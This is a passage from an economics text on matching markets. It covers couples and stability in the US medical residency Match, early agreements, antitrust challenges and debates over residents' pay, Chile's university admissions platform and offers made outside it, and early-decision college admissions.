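The Match began to lose participants in the 1970s, when more students were marrying each other and wanted two jobs in one city. At first the organisers asked each couple to name a leading member. They matched the leader in the usual way and then struck distant hospitals from the partner's list. A couple could end up with one good job and one bad one, even if they would have preferred jobs at two hospitals elsewhere that would gladly have hired them. The couple and those hospitals then had a reason to deal directly. The match was stable for the submitted lists, but couples could not use those lists to rank pairs of jobs.

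In the 1980s the Match let couples rank pairs of jobs, but when couples do this, a stable match may not exist. In the following market, each hospital has one place.

| | Preferences |
|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1, 3 |
| Hospital B | 3, 2 |
| Applicant 3 | A, B |
| Applicants 1 and 2, a couple | 1 at A with 2 at B, otherwise no job for either |

1. If the couple gets both jobs, applicant 3 has none. B prefers applicant 3 to applicant 2, so B and applicant 3 block the match.
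2. If applicant 3 goes to B, the couple leaves and A is empty. Applicant 3 prefers A, so A and applicant 3 block the match.
3. If applicant 3 goes to A, B is empty. A prefers applicant 1, and B would rather have applicant 2 than nobody, so the couple and the two hospitals block the match. This leads back to the first case.

When all applicants are single, a hospital never regrets a rejection. Here, hospital A rejects applicant 3 to hold applicant 1, then loses applicant 1 because another hospital has dropped applicant 2.

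Roth and Peranson's redesign, in use since 1998, deals with this by reconsidering earlier rejections. Single applicants propose first, and couples then enter one at a time. When a couple withdraws from a hospital that would now prefer an applicant it rejected, the algorithm reconsiders the applicants that hospital turned away. The algorithm could in principle run forever, but it found a stable match every time its designers tried it on the lists from earlier years. Doe (2025), in *Essays in Matching Theory*, cites their finding that the adjustments barely change who goes where. Kojima, Pathak and Roth gave a reason in a 2013 theorem, which shows that when couples are a small part of a large market, the chain of displacements one couple starts will seldom reach another couple.

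### Promises after the interview

Applicants send their applications in September, and most interviews end by the new year. Both sides submit their lists in February, and the results come out in March. Doe observes that neither side learns much more about the other after the interviews. Insurance against bad news about quality, which explains early contracts in many other markets, therefore has little role in this period. Yet hospitals and applicants still try to reach agreements before they submit their lists.

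The Match's rules let applicants and hospitals say that they are interested in each other, but neither may ask for a statement that implies a commitment to a particular ranking. Doctors in many specialties have surveyed applicants about how well hospitals follow this rule. In Doe's summary, about 15% of applicants said that a hospital had told them they were "ranked to match", meaning high enough on its list to be sure of a place. About 5% reported an incentive to commit early, and about a quarter had changed their list after improper contact. Around half of the hospitals' programme directors thought that an applicant had informally promised to rank them first. These surveys give only a rough idea of the practice, because typically about half of those approached replied, and directors admitted to much less than applicants reported.

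If an applicant and a programme both keep a promise to rank each other first, any stable match will pair them. But lists are confidential, so neither can check that the other kept the promise. Because applicants propose in the algorithm, an applicant whose second-choice programme says they are "ranked to match" should still rank their first choice first. The quarter of applicants who changed their lists were therefore probably making a mistake, unless the conversation had changed their opinion of the hospital.

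A hospital has more to gain, because it cannot easily tell who is interested. American medical students who matched in 2025 had sent a median of 37 applications. Aamir Hussain, a dermatologist who gave evidence to the House Judiciary Committee, applied to all of the roughly one hundred dermatology programmes and ranked every one. He blamed the rule against commitments, arguing that applicants who cannot learn where they stand apply everywhere. Roth (2026), in *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency*, blames electronic application systems, which have moved congestion from offers to applications and interviews. The two explanations are compatible, but the rule cannot have caused the increase in applications alone, because it is much older.

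### A less desirable hospital that moves first

Doe's model shows who benefits when some of these early agreements hold. Two hospitals, H and L, have the same number of places and rank doctors by the same score, from 0 to 1. There is an even chance that every doctor prefers H; otherwise, half prefer H and half prefer L. H is therefore more popular on average, but neither hospital knows in advance which case holds.

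Before the clearing house runs, each hospital privately makes early offers to any doctors it likes. A share r of the doctors would rather be certain of their second choice than wait, so they accept an early offer, choosing the hospital they prefer if they have two. The others always refuse. An accepted offer binds both sides. The clearing house then produces a stable match among everyone left.

Doe proves that there is a single equilibrium, in which each hospital makes offers to every doctor who scores above a cutoff. If each hospital has places for a share c of the doctors, H's cutoff is 1 − 4c/(3 + r) and L's is 1 − 6c/(3 + r), so L makes offers to lower-scoring doctors than H does. For example, if each hospital has room for half of the doctors and half of the doctors accept early offers, H's cutoff is 0.43 and L's is 0.14. The table gives the average score of the doctors each hospital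 ends up with.

| | Everyone waits | With early offers |
|---|---|---|
| H, when all doctors prefer it | 0.75 | 0.745 |
| H, when tastes are split | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| H, on average | 0.625 | 0.607 |
| L, on average | 0.375 | 0.393 |

H does not make offers below 0.43 because it can do better by waiting if all the doctors turn out to prefer it. If tastes turn out to be split, H would want many of the doctors it passed over, but L has already signed those who were willing. In that case, 7% of all doctors are at L although they prefer H, and H would rather have them than some of the doctors it got. L gains exactly what H loses, and this amount grows with r.

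A rule that makes doctors more reluctant to accept early offers can also lead hospitals to make more of them, because a hospital risks less by making an offer when fewer doctors accept. If r falls from a half to a tenth, L makes offers to 97% of the doctors instead of 86%, and H to 65% instead of 57%. A rise in early offers therefore does not show that the rule has failed.

Doe assumes that some doctors prefer an early offer but does not explain why, and this is what most needs explaining. He does not work out how doctors fare overall, and he expects the proof to be hard to extend to more than two hospitals. Early agreements in his model are also binding, while a promise about a confidential list is not. The model therefore fits contracts signed outside the Match, which were common until 2013, better than it fits promises made by telephone in January.

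### The All In rule and the penalties

From 1972, hospitals in the Match had to use it to hire final-year students from American MD-granting medical schools, but they could still sign other applicants directly, such as graduates of foreign schools. A study that the NRMP's board ordered in 2009 found that more than a third of programmes in the participating specialties offered places outside the Match, and that one resident in seven had got a job that way. These were pre-arranged matches of the kind Sönmez's theorem concerns.

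The NRMP responded with the *All In* rule, which took effect in 2013. A programme that takes part must try to fill all its positions through the Match or another national matching scheme. According to the House Judiciary Committee, 35% of programme directors in internal medicine opposed the rule. In a survey that Doe quotes, their most common concern was that smaller programmes and those in less attractive places would find it harder to recruit. Doe's model predicts the same effect, but a prediction by directors who stood to lose from the rule is weak evidence that they did lose. Within two years the Match had gained more than 2,800 positions, an increase of nearly 11%, though some of these may have been newly created. In 2020 it also absorbed the separate match for doctors of osteopathic medicine (DOs), who train in their own medical schools.

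The Match result commits both sides, and only the NRMP can release them, for serious hardship. If an applicant withdraws, the NRMP marks them as a violator in the system that hospitals use, and it may bar them from future matches for one to three years, or permanently. The committee reproduces the case of an applicant who had matched to a post starting in July 2024. She wrote in March of that year to say that she could not take it, and the NRMP barred her for a year.

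A stable match should not need penalties for ignoring its result, but applicants and hospitals submit their rankings in February and jobs begin in July. By then an applicant may have fallen ill or married, and a hospital that loses a resident may find that the other good candidates have already committed elsewhere. The penalties deter both sides from backing out if they change their minds. They also stop a hospital and an applicant from agreeing in advance that one of them will ignore the result.

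Applicants without a place can enter a second round, the Supplemental Offer and Acceptance Program, in which hospitals make offers that expire after two hours. In 2025, 13,670 applicants were eligible for 2,521 places. The Match thus keeps a small market of exploding offers for unplaced applicants, at the stage when refusing an offer is riskiest for them.

### *Jung v. AAMC*

In May 2002 Paul Jung and other residents sued the NRMP, the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), several other medical organisations and a group of teaching hospitals. The residents argued that the Match replaced competition for residents with central allocation and so kept their pay low and uniform, violating the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. First-year residents earned an average of about $35,700 in 2000–01, or around $10 an hour by the plaintiffs' estimate.

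In February 2004 a federal judge dismissed the claims against some defendants but let the case go ahead against the NRMP, the AAMC and others. The judge held that the residents had adequately alleged an agreement to restrain competition. The court had not yet weighed any evidence on whether the agreement existed or how it affected pay.

Two months later Congress added a section on the Match to an unrelated pensions bill. It held no hearings on the section. Under the section, it is not an antitrust violation to sponsor, run or take part in a matching programme for medical residents, and litigants cannot use participation as evidence in an antitrust case. In August the judge dismissed the case, remarking that the plaintiffs were understandably frustrated because Congress had taken away a significant court victory.

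The courts have therefore never decided whether the Match breaks the law. At the hearing transcribed in the House Judiciary Committee's *The Match Monopoly* (2025), Sherman Marek, who brought the case, said that repealing the exemption would leave the Match in place and let courts examine it. Thomas Miller of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research institute, thought the trouble came from the conditions around the algorithm and suggested narrowing the exemption rather than repealing it.

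### Do the rules hold down pay?

The case against the Match is that workers usually raise their pay by taking one employer's offer to another, but residency applicants cannot, because they are already bound to accept an offer when they receive it. They also cannot easily avoid the Match, because they need a residency to work as doctors and the All In rule leaves hardly any programmes outside it. According to the committee's staff, first-year residents earned $66,712 on average in 2024, about half as much as nurse practitioners, who have less training. Adjusted for inflation, residents earned more in 1971. The gap between the bottom and top quarters of first-year salaries was only $9,000, compared with more than $39,000 for nurse practitioners. When the University of New Mexico lost its eight neurosurgery residents in 2019, its hospital hired 23 nurse practitioners and physician assistants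 to do their work.

NRMP replied in an open letter in December 2025, before the staff report appeared, and republished it in April 2026 in response to the report (NRMP 2025). It argues that the Match does not set salaries or stop anyone from negotiating them. It attributes low pay to the government's decisions about how many positions to fund and how much to pay for them, and to applicants outnumbering places. It says repeal would change neither and would risk bringing back the offers of the 1940s. What happened in gastroenterology after its match collapsed supports this last point.

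Some of the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

- The fall in pay since 1971 cannot be due to the creation of the Match, which was then nineteen years old, although the rule of 1972 and the All In rule did strengthen it later.
- Before 1952, hospitals raised salaries to compete for interns, as the committee points out. But they then had almost two posts for every student. In 2025 there were 52,498 registered applicants for 43,237 positions.
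- The cost of replacing the residents in New Mexico shows that residents are worth more than their pay. It leaves open whether the Match is the reason.
- Jason Melehani, a former resident at Stanford, told the committee that Stanford's orthopaedic surgeons once wanted to offer a very strong candidate more money, and the university refused because everyone had to be on the same scale. The university's own policy stopped the offer, not a rule of the Match. A defender of the lawsuit can answer that Stanford could afford the policy only because its rivals had similar ones.

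Senator Mike Lee's office states in *Lee Introduces Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act* (2026) that the Match prohibits residents from negotiating their salaries. The House committee's staff, who also favour repeal, concede that it does not specifically prohibit this, but argue that negotiating is futile without a competing offer.

### What economists found about pay

Jeremy Bulow and Jonathan Levin gave the lawsuit its best theoretical support in *Matching and Price Competition* (2006). In their model each firm hires one worker and, like a hospital, must set its wage before it knows which worker it will hire. Suppose firms 1, 2 and 3 and workers 1, 2 and 3 have productivities equal to their numbers, and a pair's output is the firm's productivity times the worker's. Workers care only about the wage, so the clearing house sends the best worker to the firm that pays most.

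If firms could bid for each worker separately, the lowest competitive wages would be 0, 1 and 3. Firm 1 would pay up to 1 more for worker 2 than for worker 1, and firm 2 would pay up to 2 more for worker 3 than for worker 2, so the stronger firms must pay at least that much more than the firm below them to keep their workers. When each firm has to post a single wage, none can set a predictable one, because a rival would offer slightly more. In equilibrium the firms choose their wages at random within certain ranges.

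| | Separate bids | One posted wage |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1's average wage | 0 | 0.02 |
| Worker 2's average wage | 1 | 0.73 |
| Worker 3's average wage | 3 | 1.56 |
| Total wages | 4 | 2.31 |
| Total profits | 10 | 11.33 |

Wages fall because firm 2 will not bid hard for the best worker when it may have to pay the same wage to a worse one. Firm 3 can then stay ahead with a lower bid. The best worker loses most, and the wage gap between good and bad workers narrows. Firms gain nearly as much as workers lose, and the small difference is output lost when a weaker firm happens to outbid a stronger one. This fits the narrow spread of residents' salaries. But the effect comes from posting wages, so it could also occur without a clearing house if hospitals posted their salaries.

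Two replies appeared in 2007. Kojima showed that the result need not hold when a hospital hires several people. Niederle pointed out that the Match lets a hospital convert an unfilled position into one of another kind. A hospital could therefore offer a well-paid position only to its favourite candidates, and have it revert to an ordinary position if none of them matched to it. In her model, this option restores competitive wages. The Stanford story suggests that some hospitals would not want to use it.

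Niederle and Roth compared fellows' pay in medical specialties that used a match with pay in those that did not, and found no sign that a match lowered it. The comparison is directly relevant because fellows do similar work at the same hospitals. But if the residency Match holds down residents' pay and hospitals pay fellows on the same scale, fellows' pay would be low in every specialty, and the comparison would not reveal the effect.

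In *An Empirical Model of the Medical Match* (2015), Nikhil Agarwal used data on who matched where in family medicine to estimate how much applicants value the features of a programme. He then calculated that even if hospitals and applicants could bargain freely, salaries would be at least $23,000 a year below the value of what a resident produces. Residents accept lower pay for better training, and good programmes have few places, so applicants in effect pay tuition through their wages. Agarwal concluded that the limited number of places, rather than the design of the Match, was the likely cause of low pay.

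Agarwal's result explains why an open market would pay residents less than they are worth to the hospital, but it does not rule out that the Match lowers their pay. It covers one specialty, in which fully trained doctors earn fairly little, and its $23,000 estimate of implicit tuition is a minimum. The committee cites an estimate that a resident's work is worth $232,726 a year, about $166,000 more than the average first-year salary. If that figure is roughly right and does not leave out much of the cost of supervision, implicit tuition would have to be several times Agarwal's minimum to explain the whole gap. On the present evidence, repeal would probably raise pay for the most sought-after applicants, who lose the most from the Match in Bulow and Levin's model, but its effect on everyone else is uncertain.

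### The claim about the shortage of doctors

Supporters of repeal also blame the Match for the shortage of doctors. Lee's office states that about 20% of American medical graduates fail to get a residency each year. That is close to the failure rate for *all* applicants, including the many who trained abroad. According to the NRMP, 97.8% of final-year students in American MD programmes who took part in 2025 found a place, as did 98.4% of those in DO programmes. Perleoni's *House Judiciary Subcommittee Reviews Medical Residency Match Antitrust Exemption* reports a similar figure from the AAMC, which opposes dismantling the Match without an alternative.

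Nearly all the positions are also full, with 99.4% filled in 2025 according to the NRMP. With so few empty places, changing how hospitals choose among applicants could place only a few more doctors. William Feldman of Harvard Medical School told the hearing that the country needed more residencies and the money to pay for them. This does not rule out a subtler version of the argument, that low pay during residency puts some good students off medicine altogether. The size of the Match's effect on those students depends on how much of the low pay it causes, which the economists have not settled.

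### The repeal bills

Representative Victoria Spartz introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act* (2025) in April 2025, and Lee introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4336* (2026), a year later. Each would repeal the 2004 section, effective on the first 18 March after the bill became law. Each went to its chamber's judiciary committee. The House bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to the tracker PolicySoup in *H.R. 3018*. The Senate bill had no cosponsors and had not come to a vote by late August, according to the tracker PolicyRisk in *S4336*.

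Litigation has moved to the stage before the Match. Roth reports that an Arizona doctor has filed an antitrust suit against the AAMC over the fees for its application service, which nearly all applicants use. According to the complaint, an applicant pays about $1,800 on average.

Repealing the Match's antitrust exemption would not by itself show whether stability is enough to hold the Match together. The All In rule and the penalties would stay in force until a court struck them down or the NRMP dropped them, and while participants cannot leave, their staying is little evidence of whether they would choose to stay. If the organisers closed the Match because they could not afford to defend it in court, that would not settle the question either.

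The Match is stable at the salaries hospitals have posted. If a hospital could offer one applicant more money, the two might form a blocking pair that does not exist at the posted salary. Higher pay after repeal would therefore not prove the Match unstable.

A court could produce a better test by striking down the All In rule and leaving the algorithm alone. Programmes could then choose, for each place, whether to sign early or wait. The years before 2013 give some idea of the result, since one resident in seven was hired outside the Match and it survived. But even then the Match was protected by a rule that hospitals could hire American final-year students only through it. If that rule also ended, hospitals just below the most popular ones would have the strongest reason to make early offers, and gastroenterology's experience suggests that it would matter whether applicants knew they could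 refuse them.

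## Chile: university places offered outside the admissions platform

Unlike the American Match under its All In rule, Chile's clearing house for university admissions left out some strong universities for decades, and students could give up the place it assigned them to enrol at one of these instead. Eight of these universities joined for the 2012 admissions. Economists have used the clearing house's records from before and after the change to estimate how much outside offers harm students who never accept one.

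### How the platform assigns places

DEMRE, the testing agency of the University of Chile, runs the clearing house, usually called the platform. Students sit an entrance exam in December, get their scores in early January and have about a week to rank programmes, each of which is one subject at one campus. Each programme publishes the weights it gives to exam papers and school marks, so a formula ranks its applicants. The platform then runs deferred acceptance with the universities proposing. Kapor, Karnani and Neilson recomputed the assignments for 2010 to 2012 with the students proposing and got exactly the same result (*Aftermarket Frictions and the Cost of Off-Platform Options in Centralized Assignment Mechanisms*, working paper, 2022; revised version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2024).

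In 2011 about 85,000 students submitted lists and 68,000 received a place. The system has grown since. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Selección en universidades consolida resultados al alza* (2026) reports that 161,911 people were selected through all the system's routes for 2026.

Before 2012 only 25 universities, most of them public, took part in the platform. Newer private universities recruited for themselves, and by 2010 eight of the largest and most selective had 32% of the combined enrollment of these eight and the 25 on the platform. The eight included Adolfo Ibáñez, Diego Portales and Andrés Bello, according to *Eight universities joined the admissions system via PSU*, a notice from the council of rectors (CRUCH). Students at both groups could get government loans and scholarships. Most outside universities used the same exam but settled their offers after the platform had announced its results.

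Unlike the early contracts in previous sections, most of these offers came after the match. Gale and Shapley's 1962 theorem rules out mutually beneficial deals at that stage, but only between students and the universities they could put on their lists. A student placed at a traditional university could still prefer a private university outside the platform, and that university could prefer to admit the student. They were free to make a deal, because the platform does not penalise students who decline a place.

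According to anecdotal accounts that Kapor and colleagues repeat, some outside programmes also used to make students commit early by demanding a large non-refundable deposit after the platform's first results but before its waiting lists had cleared. A student hoping for a better place from a waiting list had to pay or risk losing the outside offer. A 2004 consumer protection law made such deposits refundable until teaching began.

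### How one departure reaches other students

Suppose universities A and B are on the platform and have one place each. University X has two places, and all three universities rank the students 1, 2, 3, 4 by exam score.

| | Preference list |
|---|---|
| Student 1 | X, A |
| Student 2 | A, X, B |
| Student 3 | X, B |
| Student 4 | B |

If X is on the platform, it gets students 1 and 3, A gets student 2, and B gets student 4, so every student gets their first choice.

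1. Nobody can list X, so the platform sends student 1 to A and student 2 to B. Students 3 and 4 get no place.
2. X offers its places to students 1 and 2. Both prefer X to what they have, so they leave, and A and B are empty.
3. A telephones student 2, the only person on its waiting list. If the call succeeds, student 2 moves to A, X can offer the free place to student 3, and B can take student 4. Everyone again has their first choice.
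4. If the call fails, A's place stays empty and student 2 stays at X. B takes student 3, and student 4 has no place.

Student 4 loses most, despite never wanting to go to X. Student 2 and A are also left as a blocking pair, so failed telephone calls can undo the stability the algorithm was meant to provide.

In Chile a student automatically joins the waiting list of every programme they ranked above the one they received. Programmes may also declare extra places in advance to allow for refusals, but in 2011 they still filled on average 12% fewer places than they wanted. About 4,000 students a year enrolled from waiting lists, roughly 8% of enrolment on the platform. Each university telephones its own list. An admissions officer told Kapor and colleagues that callers tried about three students for each free place. Some who said yes never came to enrol, and if too many came, the university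 admitted them all. Some students could not afford a second enrolment fee. The officer knew of universities that eventually gave up and took whoever arrived first.

To measure how refusals affected other students, Kapor and colleagues reran the platform's assignment without the students who went on to decline a place. Before the expansion, at least 27% of students would have received a programme they ranked higher than the one they got. The calculation uses only the submitted lists to measure preferences, but it overstates the final harm because some students later got better places through waiting lists. It also includes the effect of refusals unrelated to the eight universities, which is why the figure was still 20% in 2012, after they had joined.

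### What changed in 2012

The eight universities added about 350 programmes to the platform's 1,000 and about 25,000 places to its 67,000. Students could now rank all 33 universities on one list. Other private institutions continued to set their own admissions calendars, according to DEMRE's instructions to students for the next round.

Among students whom the platform assigned to one of the 25 traditional universities, the share who enrolled at one rose from 74% in 2011 to 80% in 2012. The share who left for one of the eight fell from 6% to 1%, and the share who went elsewhere or did not enrol stayed at about a fifth.

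Places at the traditional universities also became easier to get. The lowest successful score fell by more than 25 points at 30% of the programmes where it had been under 600 in 2011. Between 2010 and 2011, it had risen or fallen by that much at only 2% of programmes.

Kapor and colleagues then compared the cohorts, controlling for exam scores and school marks. First-year dropout from the traditional universities fell by about 1.1 percentage points, a drop of more than a tenth, and the share of entrants who graduated within seven years rose by about 2.5 points. Dropout fell most among women from publicly funded schools. An earlier draft of the paper, *Negative Externalities of Off Platform Options* (2019), put the fall in dropout at 2 points.

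These are real outcomes, but the comparison is between years, and the change affected all students, so there is no comparison group. Something else may have differed between the cohorts. From 2012, students could reuse their exam scores the following year, which works against the result because it made dropping out and reapplying easier. But graduation among women from private schools had already risen by 2.3 points between the 2010 and 2011 cohorts, before the platform changed, which is close to the 2.7-point rise in 2012.

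### What the model adds

To estimate how much students gained, Kapor and colleagues built a model of the whole admissions season and fitted it to the records of almost half a million students from 2010 to 2012. They inferred students' preferences from their lists and from where they finally enrolled. Students in 2012 ranked the eight universities directly against the others, which helps to estimate how earlier students would have ranked them. A scholarship introduced in 2011 gave free tuition on teaching courses to students who scored at least 600. The researchers used the number who switched to teaching to estimate how much money matters to students, so they could express the gains in pesos.

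The model also estimates how often universities fail to reach students on their waiting lists. It counts a contact as failed if a student qualified for a programme they had ranked higher but stayed where they were. On this measure, a traditional university reached a suitable student from another region about 7% to 20% of the time, depending on the student's sex and type of school. These rates probably understate how often the telephone calls got through, because students who answered but had changed their minds or could not pay again also count as failures.

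The first column below shows the measured change between the 2011 and 2012 cohorts. The second comes from simulating the 2012 admissions with and without the eight universities on the platform. Both columns cover all 33 universities.

| | Measured change | Effect of the expansion in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Students who enrol | +1.1 points | +3.3 points |
| Enrolled students who graduate within seven years | +2.6 points | +0.3 points |
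| Students who enrol and graduate within seven years | +2.4 points | +1.8 points |
| Average gain per exam-taker | not measurable | 263,000 pesos |

The columns show roughly the same increase in the number of students who ended up with a degree, but for different reasons. Most of the increase in the records came from enrolled students graduating more often, while nearly all of it in the model comes from more students enrolling. The model does reproduce the rise in graduation between the two years, so most of that rise must come from differences between the cohorts that are unrelated to the platform. The case that the expansion gave students more suitable programmes, and not just more places, therefore depends heavily on the comparison between years.

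The gain of 263,000 pesos is worth about $530 at the exchange rate Kapor and colleagues use, although they give $650. The average gain varied widely, from 294,000 pesos for women and 269,000 for men from publicly funded schools to only 73,000 for men from private schools. Before 2012, private-school students found it much easier to get into the outside universities. In the model, among applicants from another region who had the scores, the chance that a place was available was 60% or more for private-school men and about 23% for women from publicly funded schools. Private-school students could therefore keep their place on the platform as a fallback while they waited for an outside offer, which left other students worse off.

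Better waiting lists would have been worth much less than the expansion. With all 33 universities on the platform, successfully contacting every student would add 31,000 pesos per exam-taker, less than an eighth of the gain from bringing in the eight universities. For everyone except private-school men, improving the lists is worth more when some universities are outside the platform, because there are more vacancies to refill.

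The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. In Kapor, Karnani and Neilson's 2020 draft, the expansion accounted for somewhat more than half of the gain from expanding the platform and perfecting the waiting lists together. In the 2022 version, it accounts for nearly nine tenths.

The model suggests that taking the most selective tenth of places off the platform would harm students about 50% more than taking off the middle tenth, because strong students would then occupy places lower down and displace other students, who would displace others in turn. Removing the least selective tenth would also be harmful, because these programmes have the most trouble filling their places and students are less likely to find them off the platform.

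### Why a university may prefer to stay outside

In the example with four students, X gains by staying off the platform. It gets students 1 and 2 instead of students 1 and 3, as long as A fails to reach student 2 by telephone. Because the platform does not account for student 1 leaving, it pushes student 2 down to B, and X can then attract student 2, who would otherwise have been out of its reach.

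Ekmekci and Yenmez (2019) prove in *Common enrollment in school choice* that if all other schools have joined a common clearing house that uses deferred acceptance, a school never does worse by staying out and admitting students after the clearing house has run, and it often does better. Students are never better off when one school stays out than when all join. In a small game with one public school and two charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, both charter schools stay out in the only equilibrium in which schools do not choose at random, and students are worse off.

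Ekmekci and Yenmez also find that a school outside the system does best by admitting as late as it can. By contrast, employers of doctors and law clerks have raced to hire early, and American colleges use binding early decision. Waiting helps the school because the clearing house's result does not bind students, so the school can choose among those already placed at schools they like less. The advantage disappears when all students rank the schools in the same order, because a school cannot attract anyone who would have got into a better one.

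The eight Chilean universities do not fit this account well. Kapor and colleagues' interviews with administrators suggest that the eight wanted to join and that the platform had kept them out. The theory also leaves out some reasons for joining, such as the cost of running a separate admissions office. It better explains universities that are free to join but decline.

One remedy is to forbid outside schools from admitting students whom the clearing house has placed. The Match's All In rule and penalties work in a similar way. Ekmekci and Yenmez show that such a ban does not always lead every school to join the clearing house, although it does if schools care only about filling their places.

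Their other proposal is to include a virtual copy of each absent school. In the example, students would rank X along with the other schools, and the platform would run as if X had joined. It would place students 1 and 3 at the virtual X, student 2 at A and student 4 at B, and then leave students 1 and 3 without a place. X would admit those two afterwards, gaining nothing by staying out. For this to work, the platform needs to know how X ranks students. That is realistic for charter schools, because the law or the school district usually sets their admission rules, and for Chile's outside universities, which mostly relied on the same national exam.

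A similar problem can arise inside a single clearing house. Doğan and Yenmez, in *Unified versus divided enrollment in school choice*, study Chicago, where a student can receive places at both a selective and a non-selective school but can use only one. They prove that assigning places at all schools together is better for students, provided that a school which would admit a student from a large pool of applicants would also admit that student from a smaller one. Their result is theoretical, so it does not show how many Chicago students lose a place in this way.

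## Clearing houses that honour contracts already signed

The Match's All In rule forbids most outside contracts, and the rule that Niederle and Roth proposed for gastroenterology lets applicants back out of them. A clearing house could instead accept the contracts and match everyone else, while giving those who signed a chance at a better match. This approach is most useful where early commitments are too common to suppress, as they are at selective American colleges.

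### Early decision

A student who applies to a college by *early decision* promises to enrol if admitted and to withdraw every other application. Under *early action*, students also hear early but may still go elsewhere. At Dartmouth College, early decision filled 49% of the class of 2028, according to The Dartmouth's *Dartmouth named in lawsuit accusing universities of inflating tuition through early admissions* (2025).

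The college gains students who are almost sure to come, and the student gains better odds of admission. Higher Ed Dive reports that the University of Pennsylvania admitted 14.2% of its early decision applicants and 5.4% of all applicants for the same class. Part of this gap arises because the early pool includes recruited athletes. Christopher Avery and Jonathan Levin argued in 2010 that early applicants have an advantage because colleges want students who are keen to attend, and applying early is a way to show it.

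In return, the student commits before seeing what financial aid other colleges would offer, which matters least to families who can pay the full price. Dan McCuaig, a lawyer for students who are suing over early decision, told a court that applicants often apply early to the college where it will help them most, even if they prefer another. A college just below the most popular ones can therefore enroll strong students who doubt they would get into those colleges, as the less popular hospital does in Doe's model of early offers.

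### Who makes the promise binding

The early contracts in previous sections were worth signing only if they were binding, but an early decision promise has no legal force. The students' lawyers say on their case page, Cohen Milstein's *Early Decision Antitrust Litigation*, that admissions experts and college officials widely accept this. The lawyers allege that colleges make the promise effective by refusing to compete for a student whom another college has admitted early.

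In August 2025 current and former students of Wesleyan, Vassar and Washington University in St. Louis sued 32 colleges under the Sherman Act. They argue that a college has little reason to offer a good price to students who cannot get a rival offer, so tuition rises and aid falls. Ruby Shellaway, now general counsel of Vanderbilt, one of the defendants, made a similar argument in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2006. Lawyers for the colleges deny that any agreement exists. They say early decision is voluntary and applicants who need aid can keep their other applications open until they see the aid offer.

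On 7 August 2026 Judge Angel Kelley refused to dismiss the case against the colleges. She dismissed the claims against two application platforms and a consortium of colleges, because the students had not alleged that they had joined the agreement. *Judge Rules Early Decision Antitrust Lawsuit Against 32 Colleges Can Proceed* (Farrington, 2026) reports that the evidence she considered included a joint statement in which Ivy League colleges promise to honour commitments made to one another, and an allegation that Amherst's dean had confirmed sharing lists of early admissions with about 30 colleges. The case next goes to discovery, in which the two sides must exchange evidence. Kelley has not ruled on whether the agreement existed or raised prices, and the students still have to ask her to let them sue on behalf of tens of thousands of others.

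McCuaig said that the students object only to rival colleges agreeing to respect one another's claims on students, not to a college choosing its own admissions process. If the students win on that point, a college could still ask for an early promise, but its rivals could admit the student anyway, so the promise would be worth less to the college. The same objection might apply to a clearing house that honoured early commitments, since the colleges in it would be agreeing to respect one another's claims. Congress's exemption for the Match covers only medical residents.

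### Coalitions that include both parties to a contract

Doe asks which matches would last if the contracts held. In his model, each firm has one place, nobody is indifferent between two partners, and an *initial match* records the contracts already signed. Each agent has at most one contract, which binds both partners.

Doe requires that nobody is worse off than under their contract, because anyone can insist on keeping it. He also lets a coalition overturn a match only if the coalition is *agreeable*, which means that for every contract it includes both partners or neither. As before, no member of the coalition may lose and at least one must gain. The *agreeable core* consists of the matches that leave nobody worse off than under their contract and that no agreeable coalition can overturn. When nobody has a contract, every coalition is agreeable, and the agreeable core is the ordinary core.

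Members of a coalition compare its plan with the proposed match, so a worker can refuse to release a firm even if the plan would give the worker a better job than the existing contract does. As Doe explains in *Matching With Pre-Existing Binding Agreements* (2024), the negotiations take place before any contract ends, so that each partner can secure a replacement before releasing the other.

If any coalition may act, provided that everyone in the market still does at least as well as under their contract, there may be no lasting match. Doe's earlier draft, *Matching with a Status Quo* (2024), gives an example. Contractor 1 has a contract with city A, and contractor 2 has one with city B. Both contractors would now rather have no work, though contractor 2 prefers A to B. City A prefers contractor 2 to contractor 1, and city B no longer wants anybody. A can insist on having one of the contractors.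 If contractor 1 has the job at A, contractor 1 quits and leaves it to contractor 2, who then quits and leaves it to contractor 1. Under Doe's rule, contractor 1 cannot quit without A's consent. The only match in the agreeable core keeps contractor 1 at A and releases contractor 2 and B from each other.

Doe proves that in any match in the agreeable core, contracts end either by *mutual release* or by *trades*. In a mutual release, both partners can find someone better whatever the other does, and the result is the same as if they had never signed. In a trade, two or more pairs exchange partners.

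### Four workers and four firms

In Doe's main example, worker 1 has a contract with firm A, worker 2 with firm B and worker 4 with firm D. Worker 3 and firm C are free.

| | Preference list |
|---|---|
| Worker 1 | B, A, C, D |
| Workers 2, 3 and 4 | A, B, C, D |
| Firm A | 3, 2, 1, 4 |
| Firms B, C and D | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Worker 3 and firm A are each other's favourites, so every match that is stable when we ignore the contracts pairs them. Among those left, worker 1 and firm B are each other's favourites, so they are paired too. Firm C prefers worker 2 to the other remaining worker, so the only match in the ordinary core sends worker 2 to C. A clearing house that chose this match would break worker 2's contract with B, a firm worker 2 prefers to C.

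| | Under contract | Ordinary core | Agreeable core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | A, second choice | B, first choice | B, first choice |
| Worker 2 | B, second choice | C, third choice | A, first choice |
| Worker 3 | no job | A, first choice | C, third choice |
| Worker 4 | D, fourth choice | D, fourth choice | D, fourth choice |

The agreeable core contains only the match in the last column, in which workers 1 and 2 trade firms. Worker 3 and firm A would still prefer each other, but A needs worker 1's consent. Worker 1 would consent only if sure of getting B, and B needs the consent of worker 2, who would refuse because worker 3 would take A. Worker 3 and A therefore cannot form an agreeable coalition.

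A different match would make the same trade but send worker 3 to D and worker 4 to C. Everyone with a contract would be better off than under that contract. But worker 3 and C prefer each other to their partners in this match and have no contracts, so nobody can stop them from leaving together, and the match is not in the agreeable core.

### The Propose-Exchange algorithm

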